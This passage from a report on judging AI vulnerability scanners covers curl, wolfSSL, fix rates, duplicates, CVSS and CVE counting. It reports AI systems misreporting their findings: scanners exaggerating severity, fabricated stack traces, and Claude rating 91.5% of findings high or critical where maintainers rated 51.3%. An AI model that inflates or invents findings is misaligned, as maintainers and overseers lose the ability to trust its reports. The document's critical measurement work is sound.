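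*The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (Catanzaro, 2026) describes a similar pattern at GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux. Most AI reports were worthless for much of 2025, but most are now "pretty good". Catanzaro, a GNOME developer, considers AI scanning essential for maintaining good software, but he complains that reports often exaggerate severity and are sometimes wrong, and that fabricated stack traces (lists of function calls that show where a program crashed) are not uncommon. He blames part of this on inexperienced people who paste in whatever the AI wrote.

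Some GNOME maintainers have banned AI-generated text from reports, which Catanzaro opposes because nearly all vulnerability reports now contain such text. If a maintainer closes a report because of who or what wrote it, the closure provides no evidence about whether the flaw exists, and counting it as a false positive would underestimate the AI.

### Whether heavy auditing explains curl's results

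One defence of Anthropic's tools is that curl is an unusually hard target. People have fuzzed and audited it for years, and several AI tools had scanned it before Mythos Preview did. When few vulnerabilities remain, maintainers will confirm only a small share of even a good scanner's reports. Suppose a scanner finds 80% of the vulnerabilities in a program and also mistakes 20 ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities. If the program contains 100 vulnerabilities, 80 of the scanner's 100 reports are right. If auditors have already removed 90 of them, the scanner finds eight of the remaining ten and still makes the same 20 mistakes, so only eight of its 28 reports, or 29%, are right.

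The May scan gives this explanation some support. Its report predicted little would be found in the most heavily used parts of curl, and the scan found nothing there. Ordinary bugs were still plentiful in November, as we would expect if auditors had focused on security.

The three curl releases that followed Mythos Preview's May scan, up to October 14, fixed about 49 vulnerabilities, only one of which came from the scan. Unless curl's developers introduced most of the others over the summer, dozens were already in the code when Mythos Preview examined it. The scan therefore found few vulnerabilities partly because it missed many, and partly because there were few to find. By mid-November curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's whole history up to early May.

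wolfSSL's experience also makes auditing a doubtful explanation, since its code had been through a similar range of tests. The yields there were less different than the verdicts suggest. Eight CVE records in about two million lines is one per 250,000 lines, while curl's single vulnerability came from 178,000. The size of the two samples makes this a rough comparison, and wolfSSL did not say how much of its code the model had examined, but it gives no sign that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities more densely in wolfSSL than in curl.

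Filtering before the reports reached the maintainers probably matters too. Anthropic's researchers worked with wolfSSL through the disclosure process, so they could discard weak findings, whereas OSS Scanner sent curl everything it flagged as a vulnerability. The two projects' maintainers may also differ in what they count as a vulnerability. curl offers programmers hundreds of options, and its maintainers have to decide which misuses are the programmer's fault. To separate these explanations, the same judges would have to apply one threshold to unfiltered reports on both projects.

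## Fixes and duplicates

Counting fixes avoids part of the problem with comparing curl's verdicts to wolfSSL's, because maintainers can repair a flaw without agreeing on what to call it. Fixes are also harder to obtain than verdicts. A maintainer can accept a report in one sentence, but has to write or review a fix, test it and support it for years. An accepted fix is therefore stronger evidence than a verdict that something is wrong with the code, but weaker evidence that an attacker could use the flaw, since maintainers fix ordinary bugs too.

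### Why fixes undercount and overcount

Many real flaws go unfixed because maintainers lack time. The people who triage reports, write fixes and ship releases are mostly unpaid volunteers, as Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* points out. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and many senders can't answer the maintainers' questions.

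Delay also lowers the count. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors. Among the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. At that pace, fewer than half of a set of reports would have fixes after 90 days, even if every report were correct. Some maintainers ship a fix without announcing it, and others confirm a flaw but don't fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code.

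Counting fixes can overstate the number of vulnerabilities, because fixing a bug is often quicker than deciding whether it is a vulnerability. A maintainer can merge a one-line length check in minutes, but might need a day to work out whether an attacker could ever send overlong text. Merging the check is sensible, but the finder can then count a fixed "vulnerability" that may never have endangered anyone. Of the 45 reports that curl received in November, the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. If they repair all of these, Anthropic could truthfully report 41 fixes.

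### Fix rates by programme

Lbath and colleagues compared the share of reports that led to fixes in AI programmes with the share in older ones. The table shows most of their figures.

| Programme | Method | Reports | Fixed | Share | Fixes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | AI | 87 | 82 | 94% | Up to October 2026 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Fuzzing | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | Within 90 days of the report |
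| FuzzingBrain | AI | 62 | 36 | 58% | Up to February 2026 |
| syzbot | Fuzzing | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | Within 90 days of the report |
| Anthropic, reviewed by firms | AI | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | Up to November 2026 |
| Patch the Planet | AI | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | Up to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | AI | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | Up to November 2026 |

Syzbot is an automated system that fuzzes the Linux kernel and reports the crashes to the kernel's developers. Its reports start from crashes that actually happened, yet developers fixed only 26% of its 2019 to 2023 reports within 90 days. Since bad reports would also have a low fix rate, a rate of about 25% doesn't show whether the other three quarters of an AI system's reports are right or wrong.

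Lbath and colleagues call the programmes with the lowest fix rates "bulk" reporters and those with rates like Big Sleep's "curated". But human review alone evidently does not produce a high fix rate, since some of the bulk reporters check their findings carefully. Outside firms reviewed the 1,871 reports in Anthropic's first group, and engineers at Trail of Bits check Patch the Planet's security issues before a maintainer sees them.

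The programmes can't be ranked by these rates, partly because the reports differ in age. Anthropic sent about three quarters of its firm-reviewed reports after May 22, so those were less than six months old in early November. Big Sleep's tracker had been public since August 2025, which gave maintainers longer to deal with its first entries.

The programmes also report to different kinds of projects. OSS-Fuzz is part of the project owners' workflow, while Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, some of which probably have nobody available to respond. Severity matters too, because maintainers tend to fix the most dangerous flaws first and most of Anthropic's direct reports were probably of lower severity. Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the gaps only to how the programmes send their reports.

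Tallies differ in what they count as a reported bug. In August, Trail of Bits' public tally for Patch the Planet listed 2,036 potential bugs, including reports closed during triage. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, another 213 had fixes awaiting a decision, and 1,357 had neither. Dividing merged fixes by all reports gives a fix rate of 23%, but this counts rejected reports as unfixed flaws. Among the 679 reports with a merged or pending fix, maintainers had merged 69%. That rate overstates how often reported flaws get fixed, because people are more likely to write patches for flaws that are real and easy to repair.

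Comparing reports to the same project removes some of these differences. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used the company's MDASH harness on the Linux kernel. They sent 59 reports, which led to 38 merged fixes (64%) and 33 CVE records. That fix rate is more than twice syzbot's on the same software. However, the researchers investigated their findings before reporting them, whereas syzbot reports crashes automatically, and syzbot's rate counts only fixes made within 90 days. The researchers also built eight working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

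Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome reports naming an AI system as the finder led to a fix in a median of 16 to 26 days. The median for external reports in 2026 was 36 to 45 days. Chrome's developers clearly did not give the AI reports the lowest priority, though those reports may have been better documented or more serious.

### The MDASH pilot

Microsoft and its code-hosting platform, GitHub, also tested MDASH on six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) say the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports (*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

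*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a news report from Taiwan's 商傳媒, describes a trial in which a Microsoft model called MAI Cyber scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicate reports. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that the problems were real and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project on average. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had been officially released.

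The 56% fix rate reflects the whole process, including the seven researchers' work. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the raw findings became reports and fewer than 3% had led to a fix. Some of the discarded findings were duplicates, and the researchers may have dropped others as trivial, so the discarded findings were not necessarily false. Maintainers were not necessarily unconvinced by the 44 reports without a fix either, because they may not have gotten to some of them yet.

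The 14 released fixes are a better measure of protection than the 55, because a fix only in the development version doesn't protect most users. A released fix protects only those who install it, as Anthropic acknowledges about the patches on its dashboard. But the 55 is a better measure of whether the flaws were real, because release schedules don't depend on the finder's skill.

One of the projects was ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program. According to 商傳媒, one of its maintainers said that it usually took 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before any repair could begin, and that reports with checked suggestions made the work far more efficient. At the usual speed, a project that received 200 reports at once would need 100 to 200 hours to read and understand them.

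### What a proposed patch adds

A patch gives the maintainer something to test. Once it is in place, the proof of concept should fail and the program should otherwise work as before. But a patch can stop the proof of concept without removing the flaw. Suppose that the proof of concept for the `set_label` function, which copies text into a 16-byte space, is a string of 300 characters. Either of these lines would stop the crash if it came before the copy:

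```c
if (strlen(text) == 300) return;     /* blocks this one input */
if (strlen(text) >= 16) return;      /* prevents the overflow */
```

The first line leaves the program vulnerable to a string of 301 characters. The second removes the vulnerability, but the program then shows no label when the text is too long, and the maintainer might have preferred a shortened one. Proposing the second line is better evidence that a system understands the flaw than a crashing input alone.

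CodeMender, Google DeepMind's repair agent, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The agent checked whether each patch removed the root cause and whether it broke anything else, and forwarded only the patches that passed both checks. The 72 fixes are good evidence that an AI agent could write repairs that maintainers would accept. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of patches the agent discarded or maintainers refused. The fixes are weaker evidence that AI can find vulnerabilities, because a repair agent can start from a flaw that somebody else has found.

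Lbath and colleagues report that OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair pipeline for the company's partners, had to roll back only 0.53% of its fixes. This failure rate mostly measures how often a patch causes noticeable trouble, because nobody has an obvious reason to undo a patch that leaves the program working but the vulnerability only partly fixed.

Estimates of how often AI patches fully work vary widely. Wheeler's Open Source Security Foundation guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises a dispute over a study by the software company 1Password. The study covered complex vulnerabilities, whose fixes require non-trivial changes in several places. In 26% of attempts, AI systems fully repaired the vulnerability without materially changing the program's behaviour. In 53.9%, the patch left the vulnerability in place, introduced a new one, or both.

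Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the study used only default reasoning settings. In its own review, after excluding cases where the agent seemed to have used the official fix, it found that 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the supplied exploit. But it warned that this figure was far too high as a measure of complete repair, for the reason the 300-character example illustrates.

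The two results are compatible. If they describe roughly the same patches, about 14% failed to block the exploit, and another 40% or so blocked it but left or created another weakness. Poor prompts may explain part of the low success rate, so these systems can probably do better than 26%. That figure also doesn't apply to the many vulnerabilities that need a change in only one place.

PatchBench, a separate test on C and C++ code, included steps to prevent agents from succeeding by remembering published fixes, and it checked more than whether one sample input still triggered the bug. Wheeler reports that AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

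1Password's researchers also argued that a reviewer often has to understand a complex flaw well enough to write the fix themselves. If so, a doubtful patch saves the maintainer little time and may waste some. The ImageMagick maintainer had a better experience, but experts had checked those suggestions first.

The dispute matters more for claims that AI can repair software than for counts of discoveries, because a maintainer who merges an incomplete patch has still accepted that the code needed changing.

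### Repeats, collisions and late reports

A correct report can be useless to a maintainer who already knows about the flaw. In the simplest case, the same system has already reported it. *The Maintainer's Dilemma* describes an extreme example from outside security, in which a maintainer left an AI coding agent called Jules running on two projects while on a cruise. Over 120 proposed changes were waiting afterwards, but only about five were distinct. Jules had resubmitted them every day because nobody had merged the earlier versions. It had found real issues, but counting its proposals would overstate the number of distinct changes by a factor of about 24. The roughly 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are also repeats of Anthropic's own findings.

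Two people can also find the same flaw independently. Coordinated disclosure relies on this being rare, since keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that outsiders find about 5.7% of privately held, publicly unknown vulnerabilities each year. At a constant rate, that is about 1.4% in 90 days. If the yearly figure rose to 50%, the 90-day figure would be about 16%, and secrecy would protect users much less reliably.

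Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. At the old rate, only about one flaw in 150 would have a second finder within six weeks, and far fewer would have a third. But people publicise unusual cases, so this one can't show how much the rate has risen.

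The Linux kernel's maintainers changed their rules after different people kept reporting the same bugs. Lbath and colleagues note that the maintainers now ask reporters to treat a bug found with a language model as public. The rule fits Willy Tarreau's observation that researchers who use AI often find the same bugs. If anyone with the same tool can find a flaw, keeping it secret delays the fix without stopping attackers from finding it. Public reports are also easier for outsiders to check, but they make later discoveries harder to credit, because the second finder may have read the first report.

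A report can also arrive after the flaw has been patched, in which case even a correct finding may protect nobody. Garrity found 18 such cases in Anthropic's ledger. This can happen because the system searched an old version of the code, or because the finding waited in a queue while somebody else reported the flaw.

### Whether a duplicate shows skill

Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether or not someone else found it first. Excluding duplicates is right for measuring how much a system has improved software security, but it understates how well the system can find flaws. Anthropic's decision to count already reported bugs as true positives is therefore defensible for measuring skill, but the total is misleading if read as a count of new vulnerabilities.

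Credit for a finding depends on whether the system found the vulnerability independently. If the fix was already public, the system may have seen it. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know which version of the code the system searched, when it searched and what it could look up. A finding made before the fix still counts as independent, even if it then waited in a queue.

If five researchers use the same model and all report the same flaw, they have shown that the model finds this flaw fairly consistently, but not that it can find five different flaws. Their agreement is also weak evidence that the flaw is real, because copies of a model can make the same mistake about what the software is meant to guarantee. Agreement between a model and a human expert who worked separately is stronger evidence, and the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many flaws both missed.

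## Severity, reachability and exploitability

A count of new, fixed vulnerabilities gives each one the same weight, although one may let a stranger take over a server while another can only crash a program that few people run. Developers therefore often announce how many of their findings are rated high or critical in severity. These ratings are usually based on a score that leaves out much of what determines how dangerous a vulnerability is and depends heavily on who assigns it.

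### How CVSS turns judgements into a score

FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score runs from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and anything above that is critical. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, a rater answers multiple-choice questions about the flaw, and each answer stands for a number:

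| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? (V) | Anywhere on the network 0.85, nearby network 0.62, on the machine 0.55, physically present 0.20 |
| How complex is the attack? (X) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? (P) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| Does a user have to do something? (U) | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| How much harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A)? | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56, for each |

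If the harm stays within the vulnerable component, the score is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

The `set_label` function copies text from anyone on the network into a 16-byte space. If an attacker can use the overflow to run code, every answer is the worst one, and the score is 5.87 + 3.89, which rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker can only crash the program, confidentiality (C) and integrity (I) are zero and the score is 7.5, which is still high. A rater who also thinks the crash depends on unusual conditions will set the attack complexity to high and get 5.9, which is medium. Raters can therefore disagree about whether the same line of code belongs in a total of serious flaws.

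Version 4 replaced the formula with a table. Experts ranked 270 groups of answers, and a flaw's score depends on its group and its position within the group. The rater still has to make the same kinds of judgement.

The CVSS base score leaves out how many people use the faulty code, whether a normal installation includes it, and whether anyone is attacking it. Raters are supposed to assume a reasonable worst case. CVSS has optional metrics for some of this, such as whether a working exploit exists, but published scores often omit them.

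### FFmpeg and the 1995 video game

A dispute over one of Big Sleep's findings shows how much can depend on reachability, meaning whether an attacker's input can get to the flawed code in software as people use it. In August 2025 Google reported a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format LucasArts used in its 1990s games. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), a specially made animation can cause the decoder to write four bytes into memory it has already released.

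It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reported that the flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. FFmpeg's developers patched it, but in late October they publicly called the finding "CVE slop". They objected that a trillion-dollar corporation was running AI on people's hobby code and expecting volunteers to fix what it found, though they did not deny that the flaw was real. Google's disclosure policy added to the pressure, because within a week of reporting a flaw Google announces that it has found one, and its 90-day disclosure deadline applies even if no patch is ready.

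The complaint was partly about how much of maintainers' time minor reports take. Jacobs wrote in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* that such reports arrive with the same urgency as critical ones and can take more time than engineering does. The maintainer of libxml2, a library in nearly every operating system and browser, had recently stepped down, citing the number of minor security reports and the lack of pay.

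On the other side, Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argued that publishing vulnerabilities serves the public even if it burdens maintainers for a while. In the Hacker News thread *FFmpeg Dealing with a Security Researcher*, users made a more technical argument. They said the game's popularity doesn't matter, because an attacker can name a malicious Smush file something like `cutekitten.mp4` and send it to someone who has never heard of LucasArts. According to the CVE record, merely checking whether a file is in this format can trigger the flaw, which supports their argument. One user recalled FORCEDENTRY, a spyware attack on iPhones that used an image format hardly anyone sent on purpose.

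This argument works only if the victim's copy of FFmpeg includes the decoder. Some users were sure that standard builds leave it out, but another listed the formats that Ubuntu's version supports and found Smush among them. The list is better evidence, but it doesn't show that Ubuntu's version contained the flaw, which the CVE record places in versions from 7.1.1 up to but not including 8.0. A company that processes strangers' videos can also build FFmpeg with only the decoders it needs and run it isolated from other systems. So the flaw could endanger someone who opens a downloaded file at home but be absent from a large video service.

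Reachability analysis is a systematic way of trying to answer such questions. A tool maps which functions can call which others, then looks for a route from the places where outside data enters to the faulty function. A tool that doesn't run the program may report routes that can never occur and miss calls whose targets are set only while the program runs. One that does run the program finds only the routes that its test inputs take. Either way, somebody still has to find out which build options and settings people use.

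The FFmpeg flaw that Big Sleep found was real and the maintainers fixed it, so it counts as some evidence of Big Sleep's ability. But it may not have been very hard to find, because experts tend to spend less time on obscure code like this decoder. One Hacker News user noticed that FFmpeg had fixed other flaws in the same decoder the day before Google's report, apparently also after reports from Google.

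### Predictions, decisions and catalogues

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, adds some of what the CVSS base score omits. It is a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, as 0dayNews' *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Tracker* explains. EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. It covers only flaws with CVE records, so it can't be applied to most of the candidates in an AI developer's total. Because the model is trained on data about past attacks, it may underestimate the risk if AI makes it easy to attack flaws that were once not worth the effort.

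Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for choosing how urgently to respond to a flaw. In the version used by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the recommendation is based on whether anyone has exploited the flaw or published a way to do so, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much the organisation depends on the affected system. Recommendations range from monitoring the flaw to acting immediately. Two organisations can reach different decisions about the same flaw if one depends more on the affected system.

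The FFmpeg flaw comes out very differently on these measures:

| Measure | Result for the FFmpeg flaw |
|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 base score, from Google | 8.7 (high) |
| SSVC, from CISA | No exploitation, not automatable, total control if the attack works |
| EPSS, June 4, 2026 | 0.019%, in the lowest 6% of scored flaws |

Some of the answers behind the CVSS score are debatable. Google said that the attacker must be on a nearby network, although a video file can come from anywhere. It also said that the flaw doesn't affect availability, although corrupting memory can easily crash a program. Jacobs called the flaw "medium-impact". CISA's three answers lead to one of the two least urgent recommendations on its tree, even for an essential system. A count of serious flaws based on CVSS would include this one, but EPSS would rank it near the bottom.

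Catalogues of exploited flaws record attacks that have already happened. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue once it has reliable evidence of an attack. On November 30, 2026, 0dayNews' *KEV catalog comparison* counted 1,807 entries in CISA's catalogue, 92 in that of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and 30 in that of Luxembourg's CIRCL. The ENISA and CIRCL catalogues together included only 25 flaws that were not in CISA's.

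However, catalogues that overlap heavily can still be incomplete. VulnCheck set up vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system, as decoys in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers used eight flaws against the decoys in November, five of them within 24 hours of VulnCheck assigning their CVE identifiers. None of the eight was in CISA's catalogue by December 4. VulnCheck's own catalogue lists all eight, so it counts attacks on decoys as exploitation. A count of exploited flaws is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which catalogue it uses.

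### How Claude's severity ratings compare with maintainers'

In September 2026, Garrity compared severity ratings in Anthropic's ledger. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers therefore downgraded at least 44% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical.

This sample is not representative, because maintainers usually give no severity rating to reports they reject or never answer. If the unrated findings are weaker than the rated ones, Garrity's figures understate the true gap.

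Another kind of selection exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic reports the most serious-looking findings first. As of May, Claude had rated 27% of all candidates high or critical, compared with 91.5% in Garrity's sample. Findings chosen for their high ratings tend to include more that Claude overrated, so a second rater would rate them lower on average even if Claude's ratings of all candidates were accurate on average.

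Selection seems unlikely to explain a gap this large by itself, and outside firms also confirmed only 62.4% of the findings they checked in May as high or critical. But the ledger doesn't contain the CVSS answers behind Claude's ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude misjudges the attacker's position, the complexity of the attack or the harm. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used a generic prompt and thought that one written by a severity expert might produce much more accurate ratings. Stenberg's criticism was broader. In his October slides, he called AI great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". That weakness would explain ratings that are too high, since a model that doesn't know how people use a program may overestimate how much of it an attacker controls. Maintainers can rate bugs too low, because a high rating puts pressure on them to release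 a fix quickly.

Lbath and colleagues compared CVE records that name an AI system as the finder with other records from the same issuers. Throughout 2026, about the same share of each group was rated high or critical. They used the issuer's own CVSS score where there was one, otherwise CISA's, and if neither existed, the score from the US National Vulnerability Database.

This result is compatible with Garrity's, because Claude can exaggerate the severity of flaws that other people judge to be about as serious as usual. The maintainers' 51.3% is also close to the share for all CVE records, which Lbath and colleagues put at 46% in 2025 and 56% from July to October 2026.

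But the comparison may make AI findings look more typical than they are. Most records name no tool, so the comparison group probably includes many AI discoveries, which makes the two groups more alike. The comparison also leaves out reports that maintainers rejected, because a flaw gets a record only after somebody has accepted it as a vulnerability.

According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, the company's researchers found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine. The analysis, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concluded that AI is changing both the types of vulnerabilities people find and how quickly they find them. This may be partly because people often direct AI systems at memory errors, which are more likely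 than many other flaws to let an attacker run code.

### A severity-weighted count

A weighted count tries to combine the number and severity of findings. It gives each severity level a weight and adds up the results:

Weighted count = (critical weight × critical findings) + (high weight × high findings) + (medium weight × medium findings) + (low weight × low findings)

Suppose that two invented systems search the same program and its maintainers accept 11 findings:

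| Severity | System A | System B | CVSS weight | Tripling weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 0 | 9.5 | 27 |
| High | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Medium | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Low | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Findings** | **4** | **7** | | |
| **Weighted count, CVSS weights** | **21.5** | **34** | | |
| **Weighted count, tripling weights** | **38** | **23** | | |

System B is well ahead under the CVSS weights, which are roughly the midpoints of the official severity bands, but System A is well ahead under the tripling weights, which make each level worth three times the level below. Both choices are reasonable. The CVSS weights use the standard scale, although a score of 8 on that scale isn't meant to represent four times the harm of a score of 2. The tripling weights suit a defender who would rather fix one flaw that gives an attacker control of a server than several that leak a little information.

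If each severity level in this example is worth r times the one below, System A scores r³ + r² + 2 and System B scores r² + 4r + 2, so B leads when r is below 2 and A leads when it is above 2. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding how many medium flaws are as bad as one critical flaw, and CVSS provides no way to decide that.

Any weighting also assumes that the severity ratings are consistent. If the maintainers re-rated A's critical finding as medium, A's score under the tripling weights would fall from 38 to 14, and B would lead under both sets of weights. A simple sum treats the flaws as separate, although attackers sometimes combine several modest flaws into a serious attack.

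Even with perfect ratings, a weighted count measures potential harm better than it measures skill. A missing password check on a server can be critical and obvious, while a low-severity memory error may take a great deal of reasoning to find. A developer can avoid choosing weights by publishing the number of findings at each severity level, along with who rated them. If one system has at least as many findings as another at or above every level, its weighted count will be at least as high under any weights that rise with severity. Neither invented system meets this condition, since A has more critical findings and B has more findings of at least medium severity.

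### Working exploits and recorded attacks

A working exploit is stronger evidence than a severity rating because it shows that an attacker's input can reach the flaw and do harm. The exploits that OpenAI and Microsoft built for the Linux kernel are therefore better evidence of danger than the same number of "high" ratings. An exploit that works against a normal installation with all its defences on is more convincing than one that needs a rare setting or a weakened copy of the program.

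Exploit tests can also produce success rates. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. The failures don't show that the flaws were harmless, because a better model or a human expert might have succeeded.

Public exploits need checking too. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, wrote that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August that year. Fake exploits written with AI were common for flaws that attracted a lot of attention, but the most frequent reason for rejecting an entry on GitHub was that it contained no exploit code. Counting flaws with a "public exploit" without opening the files would therefore overstate the danger.

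A real attack is the strongest evidence that a flaw matters. According to VulnCheck, attackers had exploited two of the 442 vulnerabilities with CVE records credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%, by November 9, 2026. One was a critical flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let people without an account read a site's database. VulnCheck put the exploited share of vulnerabilities in general near 1.4%, the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

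At a rate of 1.4%, we would expect about six exploited flaws among 442. Chance would produce two or fewer about 5% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Many of Anthropic's records are also recent, so attackers have had less time to exploit those flaws. The kinds of software may differ too, and attackers can reach a public web server far more easily than a library that reads obscure files.

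If the lower exploited share is real, the flaws may be less useful to attackers than their severity ratings suggest. Garrity used the figures to question Anthropic's warnings about danger. But coordinated disclosure is also meant to lower that share. If every user installed every fix before attackers learned about the flaw, the share would be zero no matter how dangerous the flaws had been.

The Next Web described a dangerous flaw of this kind in May 2026. Criminals had used an AI model to find a logic error in a login system and were planning a mass attack, but Google discovered the plan and worked with the vendor before the attack could take place. A catalogue of mass attacks would therefore miss this flaw. A count of AI companies' own discoveries would also miss it, because criminals found it.

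Attackers may also ignore a dangerous flaw because another is more useful to them. More than 100 CVE records for OpenEMR appeared in November 2026, and VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on only six of those flaws. The others may still have been dangerous, since an attacker who can already steal the database password has little need to exploit another flaw.

Lbath and colleagues also reach no firm conclusion about public records as a whole. Defenders may be keeping up with more serious flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely, or may be using it in ways that catalogues don't capture. A more informative study would compare AI-found flaws with others of the same severity and age in the same products, and check how quickly users installed the fixes.

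## CVE records as a unit of counting

Exploited shares, EPSS scores and many comparisons of severity use the CVE record as their unit. Each record is public, has its own number and exists only because some organisation accepted that the vulnerability was real. But a record can cover one flaw or more than a hundred, and many real flaws never get a record. The number of records a search for vulnerabilities produces depends partly on who reported the flaws, whose software contained them and who issued the identifiers.

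### Who issues identifiers, and for what

The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to issue identifiers for flaws in a defined range of products. Many CNAs make the software themselves, while others are researchers, bug bounty companies or national response teams. Under the program's rules, the CNA whose range best fits the flawed product gets the first chance to issue an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another CNA to issue the identifier. If the flaw is still private and the CNA agrees that it is real but won't issue an identifier, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort to issue one.

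Maintainers can fix a flaw without giving it a CVE ID. The CVE rules recommend disclosing a flaw and giving it an ID if it could do significant harm or if users need to act on it, but they don't require this. They also advise against giving IDs to flaws in software that was never publicly available, so the vulnerabilities that Google's agents catch before a Chrome release will probably never have CVE records, however serious they are.

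To decide how many identifiers to issue, a CNA considers whether each flaw can be fixed independently of the others. Take the `set_label` function, which copies text of any length into a 16-byte space:

| Situation | CVE identifiers |
|---|---|
| Ten parts of a program call the same faulty function | 1 |
| Ten parts of a program each contain their own version of the mistake | 10 |
| The CNA can't tell whether the ten mistakes need separate fixes | 1 |
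| Twenty products include the same faulty library | 1 |
| Twenty companies each make the mistake in code they wrote themselves | 20 |

In the first case, an AI system that reports every faulty call would have ten findings but only one CVE record. Under the rules, a CNA should issue an identifier if it can't decide whether something is a vulnerability, but only one identifier if it can't decide whether two vulnerabilities are separate.

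The rules for what counts as one vulnerability have changed over time. Under an older test based on the type of flaw, several similar mistakes could share an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed replacing it with a test of whether flaws can be fixed independently. VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists five versions of the issuing rules that took effect between September 2016 and May 2025, and a sixth followed in August 2026. The programme doesn't apply new rules to old records, so a count that covers many years mixes several standards.

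### How issuers differ

CNAs have a lot of discretion under these rules. The Linux kernel's developers, who issue the identifiers for kernel flaws themselves, assign one to almost any fix that might affect security. They reason that nearly any kernel bug could turn out to be exploitable and that this is often unclear when they fix it. Other CNAs are stricter. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which issues identifiers for a family of programming languages, treats functions marked as internal as outside a product's security boundary, so a flaw that an attacker could reach only by calling such a function directly would not qualify.

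These policies can strongly affect an AI developer's total. Microsoft's 38 merged kernel fixes led to 33 CVE records (87%). Of the 41 real problems that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl in November, the maintainers considered only five (12%) to be vulnerabilities. Part of the difference arose because Microsoft's researchers investigated their findings first and built exploits for some of them. But if curl's maintainers assigned CVEs to fixes as freely as the kernel's do, those 41 problems might have produced several times as many records.

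GitHub Security Advisories are easier to open. An advisory gets its GHSA identifier as soon as someone starts a draft, and many projects let the person who found the flaw do this. The maintainers can then publish the advisory, close the draft, or ask GitHub, which is a CNA, for a CVE identifier. A GHSA identifier therefore shows that the maintainers accepted the flaw only if the advisory was published.

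### What changed in 2026

In March 2026, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reported that the US government had renegotiated the contract that supports the CVE Program. This removed the expiry date that caused a panic in 2025, when the programme seemed about to lose its funding.

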